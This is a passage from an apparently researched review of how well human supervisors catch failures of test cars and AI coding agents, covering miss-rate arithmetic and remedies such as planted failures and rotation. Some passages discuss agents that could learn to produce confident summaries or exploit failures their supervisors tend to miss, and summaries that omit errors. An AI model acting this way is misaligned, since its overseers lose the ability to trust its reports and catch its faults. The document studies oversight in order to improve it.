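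Users' settings are the strongest evidence against selective checking. A careful user could allow harmless commands in advance and keep the prompt for everything else. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, but many of the rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program, which can do almost anything. Some users may not have realised how much they had allowed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off. Together, the records suggest that many users still direct the agent and judge its plans but have largely given up checking individual actions.

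These figures are also weak evidence that any given person changes. The February figures covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differ from people who try the agent and leave, and may have wanted more automation from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have intervened less because there was less to correct. The logs don't show whether this or declining attention explains the drop, and the disengagement reports for test cars have the same weakness.

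Findings on users' expertise offer some support for the more favourable reading. Anthropic found that an instruction from a novice set off about five actions and one from an expert about 12. Novice sessions had verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users at intermediate level or above. People who know a subject may be able to delegate more because they know what to ask for and what to check. But Claude judged each user's expertise partly from what they asked it to verify and how often they corrected it. Verified success also required signs such as passing tests, saved work or the user's approval, and work with an unnoticed defect could show all three.

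### Reviewing finished code

Reviewers of pull requests face the volume problem most directly, because an agent can help every colleague write more code for them to read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

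Pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a substantive review, which the researchers defined as one with a written comment, fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Over the same period, the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

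The figures suggest that reviewers lacked time more than interest. If the number of pull requests tripled while the share with a comment roughly halved, the total number receiving comments still rose by about two-thirds. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, but her approvals without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have done the same amount of careful work and approved the rest. Her attention to the average change therefore fell, but there is no evidence that she became a worse reviewer. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically, so its own policy caused part of the fall in human review.

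The company's merge rate stayed nearly flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Less human review could still have done harm, because somebody has to notice a defect before anyone reverts it, and a defect that causes trouble a year later would not appear in these data. These results could mean that human reviewers had been catching few serious defects, that the automated reviewers caught them instead, or that more defects were getting through unnoticed. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality.

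Less reassuringly, the model estimated that at the level of AI use developers had reached by April 2026, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The company's records did not show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults that nobody had had time for or new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is slight evidence against AI introducing new faults.

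Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer can read 60 lines carefully, find nothing wrong and approve without a word, or comment on a variable's name without understanding what the code does. After the goal was set, AI-authored pull requests at the company drew about 9 per cent more human comments than others and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first review, even after adjusting for size. The evidence from public software projects is just as mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than human ones, although all five agents' work merged faster on average. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), projects closed most of people's AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. They approved such work faster from contributors with little responsibility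 for the code than from core members, though a cautious project would do the reverse. These findings could all be true if a minority of AI-written changes attracts long discussion and the rest attract none.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that human review comments per line of code fell over time in leading open-source AI projects as output grew. This too could reflect longer code changes as well as less attentive reviewers. They argue that the volume of AI output can overwhelm supervisors long before any single piece of it is too difficult for an expert, and the company's figures fit that argument well. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code any more. He has the skill to read it, so his case reflects the amount of work and his reliance on the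 models.

### Whether supervising wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim than any of these studies, that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is Bainbridge's point about unused skills, applied to people whose agents now do the work that kept them in practice, so rest would not restore their ability to judge the code.

Bodkin and colleagues' evidence includes decades of research on automation, developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. The essay writers were using AI to do their own work, not checking whether an agent was fit to act alone. Bodkin and colleagues also cite more relevant randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding, reading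 and debugging code, which are the skills a reviewer needs. The experiments show people failing to acquire skills, though, and an experienced reviewer might keep hers for a long time.

In the programming experiment, people who knew more Python caught more silent defects, which supports one part of the argument. If supervising agents reduces people's knowledge, they should catch fewer defects. Nobody has yet shown this loss of knowledge by testing the same supervisors before and after months of the work, so "oversight degrades the overseer" remains a plausible prediction.

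Mitchell and colleagues add that poor supervision could make the agent worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals from users, such as approvals. If tired users approve confident summaries without reading the work being summarized, training may reward agents for producing confident summaries. Users would then approve the next version's work more easily, even though it would be harder to check. An agent might also learn which failures its supervisor tends to miss. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened to any deployed agent. It would matter during a supervised stage, when developers are likely to be collecting approvals and improving the agent at the same time.

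Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it works, and because agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. Participants in the programming experiment improved within a single session once they saw which defects they had missed. This suggests that people can adapt when they get such feedback, but most supervisors do not get it.

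## What missed failures do to the stage's safety and its record

A failure that the supervisor misses may hurt someone, and if it doesn't, usually nobody records it. Hardly anyone has measured the quantities that determine how much this matters, but simple arithmetic shows how they combine. The figures below are illustrative except where they come from a named study.

### How a better system can do more harm

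Let *f* be the number of failures per hour, *m* the probability that the supervisor misses a failure, and *h* the chance that a missed failure does harm. Then

harm per hour = f × m × h

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, make a similar calculation. They treat the car and its supervisor as one system, whose failure rate on the road includes the car's failure rate multiplied by the share of those failures the supervisor doesn't deal with. They warn that a supervisor's ability does not change in proportion to the car's failure rate, so safety becomes harder to assure as the car matures. A developer should therefore show that the supervisor is alert and handles failures adequately, and that the car fails in a pattern a person can supervise.

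Suppose a system fails once in ten hours (f = 0.1) and its supervisor misses one failure in 20 (m = 0.05). She misses 0.005 failures an hour. A year later the system fails only once in 100 hours, but she has relaxed and misses 70 per cent of its failures, or 0.007 an hour. Missed failures are now 40 per cent more frequent, so the stage is more dangerous even though the system fails a tenth as often.

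Harm rises whenever m grows by a larger factor than f shrinks. Here f fell tenfold and m rose 14-fold, so harm rose. But m cannot keep growing this fast for long, because it cannot exceed 1. The table continues the example with invented miss rates.

| Failures per hour (f) | Share missed (m) | Missed failures per hour | Hours between missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.005 | 200 |
| 0.03 | 25% | 0.0075 | 133 |
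| 0.01 | 70% | 0.007 | 143 |
| 0.005 | 90% | 0.0045 | 222 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The stage is most dangerous in the middle, when the system fails too rarely to keep the supervisor alert but still too often to run without her. Once it fails less than once in 200 hours, the stage is safer than it was at the start, even if she misses every failure.

Real supervisors may not follow such a curve. When tools became 50 times rarer in Wolfe and his colleagues' picture searches, people's miss rate only quadrupled, so they missed fewer tools in total. The participants in the 1993 flight simulation who missed two-thirds of the failures could have seen their miss rate rise by a factor of 1.5 at most. For harm to rise, the supervisor must start out catching nearly everything and then lose attention quickly. A driver who corrects her car several times an hour may well start out that way, but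 nobody has followed such a driver until her car rarely erred.

Harm can rise as an agent improves, even if its supervisor behaves sensibly. The administrator's check costs $5 of his time and prevents a $2,000 loss when a restart is wrong. If one proposal in 300 is wrong, skipping a check loses $6.67 on average, so he should check them all. If the agent improves to one in 500, skipping loses only $4, so he should stop checking. Damage then rises from nothing to $4 a proposal, although the total cost, including his time, falls from $5 to $4. This benefits his company, but a similar change in a test car would be a bad one, because the operator would save the effort and a pedestrian would suffer the damage.

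The worst case may be a system that suddenly deteriorates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that a car's record can improve overall even though some software updates make it worse. Suppose an update takes the system in the third row back to one failure in ten hours. The supervisor is used to a system that rarely fails and still misses 70 per cent of failures, so missed failures rise to 0.07 an hour, 14 times the rate when she first watched a system this unreliable. On average, she would miss more than two failures before catching one, which might make her pay closer attention again.

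### What the record leaves out

Suppose a system fails once in 100 hours and its developer runs the supervised stage for 10,000 hours, about a year's work for five people. The system fails 100 times. If one missed failure in 20 does harm (h = 0.05), two supervisors would leave very different records.

| | Supervisor who catches 95% | Supervisor who catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Caught and recorded | 95 | 30 |
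| Missed, with harm | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Missed, without harm, and unrecorded | 4.75 | 66.5 |
| Total on the record | about 95 | about 34 |

The same system looks nearly three times better under the less attentive supervisor. If a single supervisor's catch rate fell from 95 to 30 per cent over the stage, the developer's charts would show steady progress even though the system had not changed.

Harm eventually reveals an inattentive supervisor, but this can take a long time. If only one missed failure in 1,000 does harm, there is a 93 per cent chance that none of her 70 misses hurts anyone. Uber's cars had driven their Tempe loop about 50,000 times when one of them killed Herzberg.

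In principle, a developer could estimate m from the record, though only after people have been hurt. The number of harms divided by the product of h and the number of catches equals m/(1 − m), so three harms and 30 catches imply that the supervisor misses 67 per cent of failures if h is 0.05. But they imply that she misses only 17 per cent if h is 0.5, and nobody knows h any better than m.

Take-over counts include unnecessary take-overs and omit the ones that should have happened but didn't. Zhao and colleagues expect missed take-overs to become more common as driving software improves, because drivers will understand less of what is happening and will be slower to believe that the car needs help. They also warn that using the take-over rate as a measure of safety gives developers a reason to improve the rate instead of safety.

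A clean record is also weaker evidence than the usual statistics suggest. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than about 3/*n* times an hour. After 3,000 clean hours, that means less than one failure per 1,000 hours, provided that someone would have noticed any failure. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, dropped that assumption for software tests and found that the usual confidence was too high. If a supervisor catches only 30 per cent of failures, the same 3,000 hours support a limit of only one failure per 300 hours.

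More testing does not always fix this. Ammann and his colleagues showed that testers may be unable to reach the confidence they want unless they make very strong assumptions about how failures are detected. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the supervisor cannot recognise the system's typical failure. A bad system would then produce a clean record at least one time in ten, however long the test lasted, and the testers' confidence could never exceed 90 per cent.

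The same gap exists for software agents. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collects silent failures from one AI-agent system in live use. It can include only failures that someone eventually noticed, so nobody knows how long the worst ones go undetected. Asking the supervisors would not fill the gap either, since in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, confidence was a poor guide to missed defects.

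### A record of the person and the machine together

A harm-free record reflects how the system and its supervisor perform together. The attentive supervisor above has a 78 per cent chance of finishing her 10,000 hours without anyone being hurt. If she does, and the developer then lets the system act alone, the unchanged system will do harm on average once in 2,000 hours instead of once in 40,000. The developer should expect five harms in the next 10,000 hours.

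With the inattentive supervisor, harm occurs about once in 2,900 hours, so removing her changes the rate little. Her harm record is close to a fair test of the machine, but only because she barely protected the public during the stage. With a better supervisor, the absence of harm is weaker evidence about the machine, and her list of catches is stronger evidence. A developer who doesn't know how attentive the supervisors were therefore can't tell which record to trust.

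In a paper by Waymo staff, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that an event in a car with an operator may end differently than it would have without one, because the operator sometimes takes over to avoid a collision. To address this, they simulated what the car would have done, as described below.

### Failing in the same conditions

The product f × m is correct if m is the supervisor's miss rate for the failures the system makes. A developer is more likely to measure m on something convenient, such as dummies on a closed course. Using that figure assumes that the supervisor catches the system's own failures just as reliably.

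*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) does this kind of multiplication for a person working alongside an AI assistant. If the person notices 80 per cent of hazards and the assistant notices 60 per cent, then 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 per cent, get past both. The paper says the benefit depends on their errors being weakly correlated. The 8 per cent figure is exact only if the errors are independent.

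The correlation can matter a great deal. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied specialists who read breast X-rays with a computer that marks suspicious features. When a patient has cancer, they write the chance that both reader and computer miss the signs as the product of the two miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when they tend to fail on the same cases. They illustrate the problem with hypothetical figures of realistic size.

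| Cancer cases | Share of cases | Computer misses | Reader misses if the computer does | Reader misses if the computer does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

The computer misses about 10 per cent of all cases and the reader misses 19 per cent. If their misses were independent, they would jointly miss about 2 per cent. But they jointly miss 4.8 per cent, and three-quarters of those joint misses are difficult cases, which make up a tenth of the total.

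Strigini and colleagues use the example to compare two improvements to the computer. Cutting its misses tenfold on easy cases lowers the reader's overall miss rate only from 18.9 to 18.7 per cent. The same cut on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1 per cent. A developer who looked only at the computer's average performance would probably work on the common, easy cases and barely improve safety.

The same arithmetic applies to test cars, even though a test car acts and its operator corrects it, whereas the reader decides each case and the computer only advises. Dark streets and people crossing where nobody expects them may be difficult for both the car and its operator. Green argues that many ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, which implies that Uber's software failed in conditions where people also fail. If he is right, a catch rate measured in daylight would have been far too high for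 Mill Avenue at night.

Ordinary development can make this problem worse. Engineers fix the failures they know about, and supervisors mainly report the ones that are easy to see. Suppose that 80 of a system's 100 failures are obvious and the supervisor catches 95 per cent of them, while the other 20 are subtle and she catches 30 per cent. She catches 82 per cent overall. If the engineers then remove 75 of the obvious failures and none of the subtle ones, her catch rate drops to 43 per cent, although she is paying as much attention as before. A developer who saw the drop might blame complacency and give her more breaks, which would not help.

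However, Strigini and colleagues note that readers might become less attentive as the computer improves, or might see its failures too rarely to notice any improvement. In the second case, m would not change and a better machine would be safer.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives another reason not to exaggerate the effect of shared failures. It models a car whose driving software errs more often when its perception has failed. Perception seldom failed under the chosen parameters, so such double failures were much less likely than driving errors after correct perception, and the dependence between the two kinds of error had little effect on safety. This result is much less reassuring for a supervisor who may miss most failures, because it assumes that one partner is very reliable.

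### Recovering missed failures from logs

A failure that nobody noticed may still have left a trace in the car's logs. A developer could search the logs of uneventful drives for signs of one, such as a person the car detected and then repeatedly reclassified, as Uber's car did with Herzberg.

Waymo has published the most detailed example of a related method. Schwall and colleagues studied 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. For each occasion when an operator ended automated driving, the researchers fed the car's position, speed and recorded sensor data into the software version it had been running, and simulated the next few seconds as if the operator had done nothing. If the simulated car overlapped with another road user's recorded position, they replaced that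 person's recorded movement with a model of how people try to avoid collisions, because a driver behind, for example, might have braked.

The operators' cars and the driverless ones made contact with something 18 times, and the simulations added 29 contacts that operators had probably prevented. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo, while 14 of the 29 simulated ones were collisions at an angle, mostly with vehicles turning or crossing. Anyone who looked only at the actual contacts would have misjudged which situations were hardest for the car. Fewer than one take-over in 1,000 led to a simulated contact, so a raw count of take-overs would have overstated how many contacts the operators prevented.

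Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". Their published results used a model that gives one response to each situation, although real drivers differ in how quickly they react. Waymo also chose the model and ran the simulations itself, so outsiders cannot easily check the count.

For a supervised stage, the more serious limit is that the simulations begin with a take-over, so they cover only the failures that operators caught. If an operator missed a failure and nothing touched the car, there was no take-over to simulate. The method adjusts the harm record for what good supervision prevented, but it doesn't reveal the 66 or so unseen failures in the example above. To find those, a developer would have to search every hour of driving, including the hours in which nobody intervened.

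Zhao and colleagues think better monitoring and log analysis might make take-over records usable, but they do not claim that anyone has done it. Searching the logs can only find what someone thought to look for, and if a sensor missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian won't be in the log. If the software that checks the logs resembles the software that drove the car, it may miss the same things, which brings back the problem of shared failure conditions.

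Software agents should be easier to replay, because a developer can restore a test environment and run the task again. *ReplayRCA* (2026) used replay to score AI models that supervised other AI agents as they worked. Over 87 runs, it measured the net damage that each supervisor prevented, counting any harm from interrupting the 25 runs that succeeded. This can't be calculated from a log of approvals. But the tests took place in an environment built for the purpose, with tasks such as issuing refunds and sending e-mails. When an agent has sent a wrong e-mail to a real customer, nobody can repeat the event to find out what would have happened otherwise.

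### Whether a system that rarely fails needs watching

A very reliable system may be safe enough without a supervisor. In the table of failure rates, a system that fails once in 1,000 hours does less harm with nobody watching than the first version did under a careful supervisor. But in the model, a supervisor never makes the same system more dangerous, since f × m × h cannot exceed f × h. A supervisor adds danger only by directly causing harm, as the sleeping Waymo operator did when he touched the accelerator.

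A supervisor can make the road less safe when failures are rare. In the fourth row of the table, where the system fails once in 200 hours and the supervisor catches one failure in ten, she prevents one harm in 40,000 hours. If she also causes one harm in 20,000 hours by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment, she causes twice as many harms as she prevents.

The developer still has to know whether the system has reached that point, and the supervised record may be wrong. If a system fails once in 100 hours and its supervisor catches 30 per cent of failures, the record will show about one failure in 330 hours. The system would seem to have passed the mark of one failure in 200 hours when it is only halfway there. MITRE (2021) adds that developers often update the software during testing, after which earlier miles may no longer indicate how safe the car is.

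Developers could ignore catches and count only serious harm, which rarely goes unnoticed, but they would then have few events to count. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars might aim for a chance of a fatal accident of about one in ten billion per mile. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence from driving alone would take about 30 billion miles without a death, and Waymo had driven just over 20 million when they wrote. They propose reducing the mileage by counting earlier evidence, such as tests of the car's safety subsystems. The assessor states only the prior belief that she can justify, for example that she is 80 per cent sure the failure rate is below some level. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement, so the result does not depend on any further optimism.

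This uses the miles better, but it cannot measure how many deaths an operator prevented during them. Only miles without an operator measure the machine alone, and Waymo had few of those in 2020. Its cars had one collision in 65,000 driverless miles, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 12,000 miles to one in 2.6 million.

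## Remedies and how well they work

Few developers can yet gather enough evidence without a supervisor, so most depend on one who pays attention. They can try to help her catch more failures or reduce the harm from those she misses. Researchers have tested many remedies, but mostly on students in sessions of an hour or two, and rarely on people who have watched the same system for months.

### A second supervisor

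Engineers often install two components where one would be enough. If each fails one time in ten and they fail independently, both fail only one time in a hundred. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey explain in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* that this may not work for people, because someone who knows that a colleague is checking the same thing may make less effort (social loafing).

In one experiment, 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They did two tasks by hand and had 144 chances to check an automated process. Some worked alone, and others shared responsibility for checking it with a partner, who sat behind a partition at the next desk. People working alone made 112 full checks on average, and people with a partner made 85. Together, two partners covered 125 of the 144 chances, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Two independent people who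 each checked as often as those working alone would have covered about 137, so the pairs achieved at best half of the gain expected from a second person.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how often people checked it, not how many failures they caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. Participants who thought that only the team's result would count found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs of them did no better than one person. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and their pairs caught more failures.

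If supervisors put in less effort when they share a task, whether two catch more failures than one depends on how well one does alone. If someone working alone finds eight failures in nine and each partner finds a quarter fewer, each partner finds six in nine. If their misses are independent, both miss one in nine, so the pair does no better than one person. But if someone working alone finds only three failures in nine, two partners who each find a quarter fewer would together catch 44 per cent instead of 33. A second supervisor should therefore help most where the first is poor, unless both are poor for the same reason, such as a dark road or a long record without failures.

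Cymek and colleagues also mention two earlier studies, one of them with aircrews, in which teams were as prone to automation bias as individuals. They cite Scott Sagan, who writes about nuclear security. He estimates that if each added person makes everyone about 15 per cent less reliable, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

The students in the laboratory could not see or talk to each other, and partners had identical jobs. In a test car, the person in the passenger seat can see a phone in the driver's lap. At Uber, that person probably did more good by being there than by watching the road. This mechanism is different from redundancy, and nobody seems to have published a trial of it. The laboratory evidence still suggests that an employer who puts two people in a car should assess each of them separately.

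### Cameras and alerts

A gaze-tracking camera follows the driver's head and eyes and sounds an alert when the driver looks away from the road for too long. It works better than a steering sensor. Uber installed such cameras after the Tempe crash.

We estimate that an alert set to sound after 3 seconds of looking away would have sounded for seven of Vasquez's 23 glances at the console in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. During her last glance, it would have sounded about 3 seconds before impact. She needed to be braking fully by about one second before impact, so she would have had less than two seconds to look up, see Herzberg and press the pedal. That alert might have saved Herzberg's life, but the earlier ones would have mattered more if they had stopped Vasquez from watching the phone.

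Reminders bring people's eyes back to the task, as they did on Volvo's test track. But more than a quarter of the drivers who received them still hit the obstacle, most because they were waiting for the car to act. A camera cannot detect that a driver is waiting for the car, because the driver is still watching the road. A camera would be even less useful to a programmer's employer, since the programmers who missed silent defects were often looking at the faulty code.

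People also adapt to alerts, as the Tesla drivers did when they learned how long they could ignore the wheel. An alert with a fixed limit of 3 seconds lets a driver look away for 2.9 seconds as often as she likes. Designers can instead count the total time she looks away in each minute, which is harder to get around.

Alerts are meant for supervisors who have not noticed their own lapses. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about AI tools knew they were not checking, and called it "more of a discipline problem" than one of awareness. Another said they might not realise it when busy. A sound can help the second person, but the first probably needs a reason to care, such as a manager who will see a report of the lapse. Cameras alone do not provide that reason, as the cases of Google's napping employees and Uber's operators showed. Uber's later practice of reporting long glances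 to a supervisor fits the finding that people stop loafing when they expect individual feedback.

### Shorter watches and rotation

In Mackworth's clock test, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept their performance up. Over two hours, that would cut the average share of signals missed from about a quarter to about a sixth. Under similar European Union rules, airport security staff should not normally examine a continuous flow of X-ray images for more than 20 minutes without a break of at least ten.

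Uber's new limit of two hours before a compulsory break was still long, because most of the decline Mackworth measured came in the first half-hour. Two people in a test car could easily swap seats every 30 minutes. Swapping is harder where the incoming supervisor needs to know what has been happening, as Bainbridge's process operators did. Someone who takes over the review of an agent's half-finished task also needs that context, and frequent rotation could leave every reviewer without enough of it.

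Shortening a watch can only restore the attention the supervisor had at the start. Even if tiredness explains the whole decline among Anthropic's testers, a break every 50 prompts would only return them to their early catch rate of 17 per cent.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate the people who oversee AI agents and train them to recognise signs of fatigue, but report no trial of either measure. Rotating people between systems might also slow the decline in attention over months, because nobody would supervise any one system for long, but each newcomer would know less about how the system tends to fail.

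### Planted failures

If supervisors stop looking because failures are rare, an employer can add harmless failures for them to catch. Airports have done this for more than twenty years with software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag. The screener presses a button if she thinks she has seen a threat. The software then notifies her if the image was artificial or if she missed one, and it records her hits and misses for the employer.

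The idea has good laboratory support. Wolfe and colleagues, whose volunteers had missed many rare tools in pictures, tried several ways of improving performance in 2007. Most failed, but it helped to interrupt the search with short bursts in which targets were common and volunteers learned at once whether they had been right. The volunteers then kept a sensible criterion when targets became rare again and feedback stopped. The signal detection account predicts this, because the bursts raise the supervisor's estimate of how often something is wrong.

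Planting test images has not made airport screening reliable. In 2015, American news organisations reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although the checkpoints used planted images at the time. The attempts also tested body scanners and hand searches, so they don't measure X-ray screening alone. But they suggest that a screener can score well on planted images and still miss what a determined person hides. Planting can also cause false alarms. In April 2006, Atlanta's airport cleared its checkpoints for about two hours after the software failed to notify a screener that the bomb on her screen was a test.

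#### Meeting failures in training

A cheaper version exposes people to the system's errors before they start work. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automatic aid raised an alarm when something broke and proposed a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the researchers made sure that these students noticed.

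In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 per cent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had met such misses in training. The difference is very large, even though it amounts to about six people. Three faults later the aid missed another, and this time 22 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second failed to notice. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one miss during the test as the others had learned from their training.

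The benefit was narrow. At the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of participants carried out the wrong repair, about equally in both groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missing alarms. Similarly, a drift out of the lane did not prepare the Volvo test-track drivers for an obstacle. A developer would therefore need to plant every important type of failure, which is difficult in a supervised stage because the worst failures are usually ones nobody has thought of.

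Checking more readings helped students spot the wrong diagnosis. Those who spotted it had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. But one in five of those who made the wrong repair had opened every reading needed to show it was wrong, without taking in the evidence.

It is much less clear how long the effect of a failure lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and found that the failures affected how people behaved afterwards more than the time worked did. This is encouraging because a few planted failures might offset many uneventful hours. But the participants used the aid for only a few hours, far fewer than an operator would.

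#### What planting adds to the record

Developers can also use planted failures to measure the catch rate, which they would otherwise have to guess. If a developer plants 40 failures over the stage and the supervisors catch 30, their catch rate is about 75 per cent, and could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 87. If they also caught 60 real failures, there were probably about 80 real failures in total, with a range of roughly 70 to 100. This estimate assumes that real failures are as easy to notice as planted ones. They are probably harder to notice, so the total is better read as a minimum.

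Planted tests are easiest to run in software. A company could insert a harmless test command into its own reviewers' prompts every week, as the vendor did with Anthropic's testers. A car developer can't make a car ignore a pedestrian on a public road. It can have the car take a wrong turn, or bring operators to a closed course mid-shift and surprise them with a dummy, but operators there know to expect a test.

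### Varying the reliability and handing the task back

In the 1993 flight simulation, people caught far more of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had reported an experiment of the same design with 24 people, in which the experimenters also switched off the automatic routine for the last 20 minutes to test the effect of a sudden collapse. The people who had worked with constant reliability got better at detecting malfunctions, but still did not do as well as those who had worked with changing reliability.

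In this experiment, people would have missed fewer malfunctions with the alternating routine, even though it left more for them to catch. It left four or five in every ten minutes, while the constant routine at its better setting left two. At the 1993 catch rates of 82 per cent for the alternating routine and 33 per cent for the constant one, people would have missed 0.8 malfunctions every ten minutes with the first and 1.3 with the second.

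Deliberately making a system worse to keep its operator alert reduces the number of missed errors only if the system is already bad. Suppose that a car errs once in 400 hours and its operator misses every error. To keep her alert, the developer runs an old version, which errs once in ten hours, for half of the time. The car now makes about 20 errors in 400 hours, and even if the operator catches 82 per cent of them, she misses nearly four instead of one. Planting harmless failures gives her the same reason to watch without causing damage.

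Handing the task back to the person for a while, which researchers call adaptive automation, looks more practical. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automatic engine display while flying a simulated aircraft. Everyone detected few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and when the automation took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had been monitoring throughout. A test operator could similarly drive one lap in five herself, which would also keep her in practice.

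Switching often between manual and automatic control does not always keep people attentive. In the 1992 report, 18 people switched every ten minutes. While a task was automated, they noticed between 25 and 50 per cent of the small deviations that the researchers had built into it. Automating one task helped them with the others, but the benefit shrank with practice. Returning to manual control did no lasting harm.

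Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, tested a system that switched a steering task between manual and automatic control based on the participant's brain waves. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain waves, and a computer turned them into an index of engagement every two seconds. Other participants received the same pattern of switches regardless of their own brain activity. Among 40 students, the system made no significant difference to performance on any task, including catching automation failures, but students who scored high on complacency potential were more aware of the situation when they used it. In a second experiment, participants pressed a button to turn the automation on for ten seconds at a time. They managed the aircraft's resources worse than people who had no control over the switches, and reported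 a higher workload.

Choosing when to switch therefore seems to be a burden, and a fixed schedule may work just as well. In a supervised stage, though, the system builds no record while the operator drives manually, so the developer gives up test miles to keep the operator attentive. No one has published a trial long enough to show whether driving a tenth of the miles manually would keep operators attentive, or whether the effect wears off after a month of regular laps.

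### Training and instruction

Telling people to pay attention is the most common remedy and among the weakest. The students who missed the first silent alarm had heard an explicit warning, and most of the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle had taken a class on what the car might fail to see. Singh and colleagues found that up to an hour of extra practice did not reduce complacency in the flight simulation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reached similar conclusions about practice and instructions.

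A simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues showed that an encouraging introduction to an automated system can do harm, so a developer should not promote its system to its own test operators.

Training can also teach people to recognise failures, which is different from making them look for failures. In the programming experiment, knowledge of Python and feedback on missed defects seemed to help, while experience with AI agents did not. The most useful training seems to be specific to the subject matter and the person's own errors. It needs to continue throughout probation, because classes in the first week cannot cover failures the system has not made yet.

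### Showing the supervisor more

Some supervisors miss a failure because their screen lacks the information they need to notice it. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati in which 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of perfect advice, the aid recommended a change of course that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. The standard radar screen shows aircraft from above, so a conflict in height is hard to see. Half of the participants also had a side view that showed heights, and they coped much better with the first failure. Their routine performance also improved slightly, so the side view apparently avoided the drawback that remedies usually have when the automation is right.

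The side view worked because it showed the raw positions of the aircraft, not the aid's interpretation of them. Approval prompts for AI agents can do the same by showing the command, the files it will change and what the agent did before. In the experiment with forbidden workflows, a log of earlier actions helped people refuse more of the unsafe requests. An agent's own summary is a poor substitute because it may leave out what went wrong.

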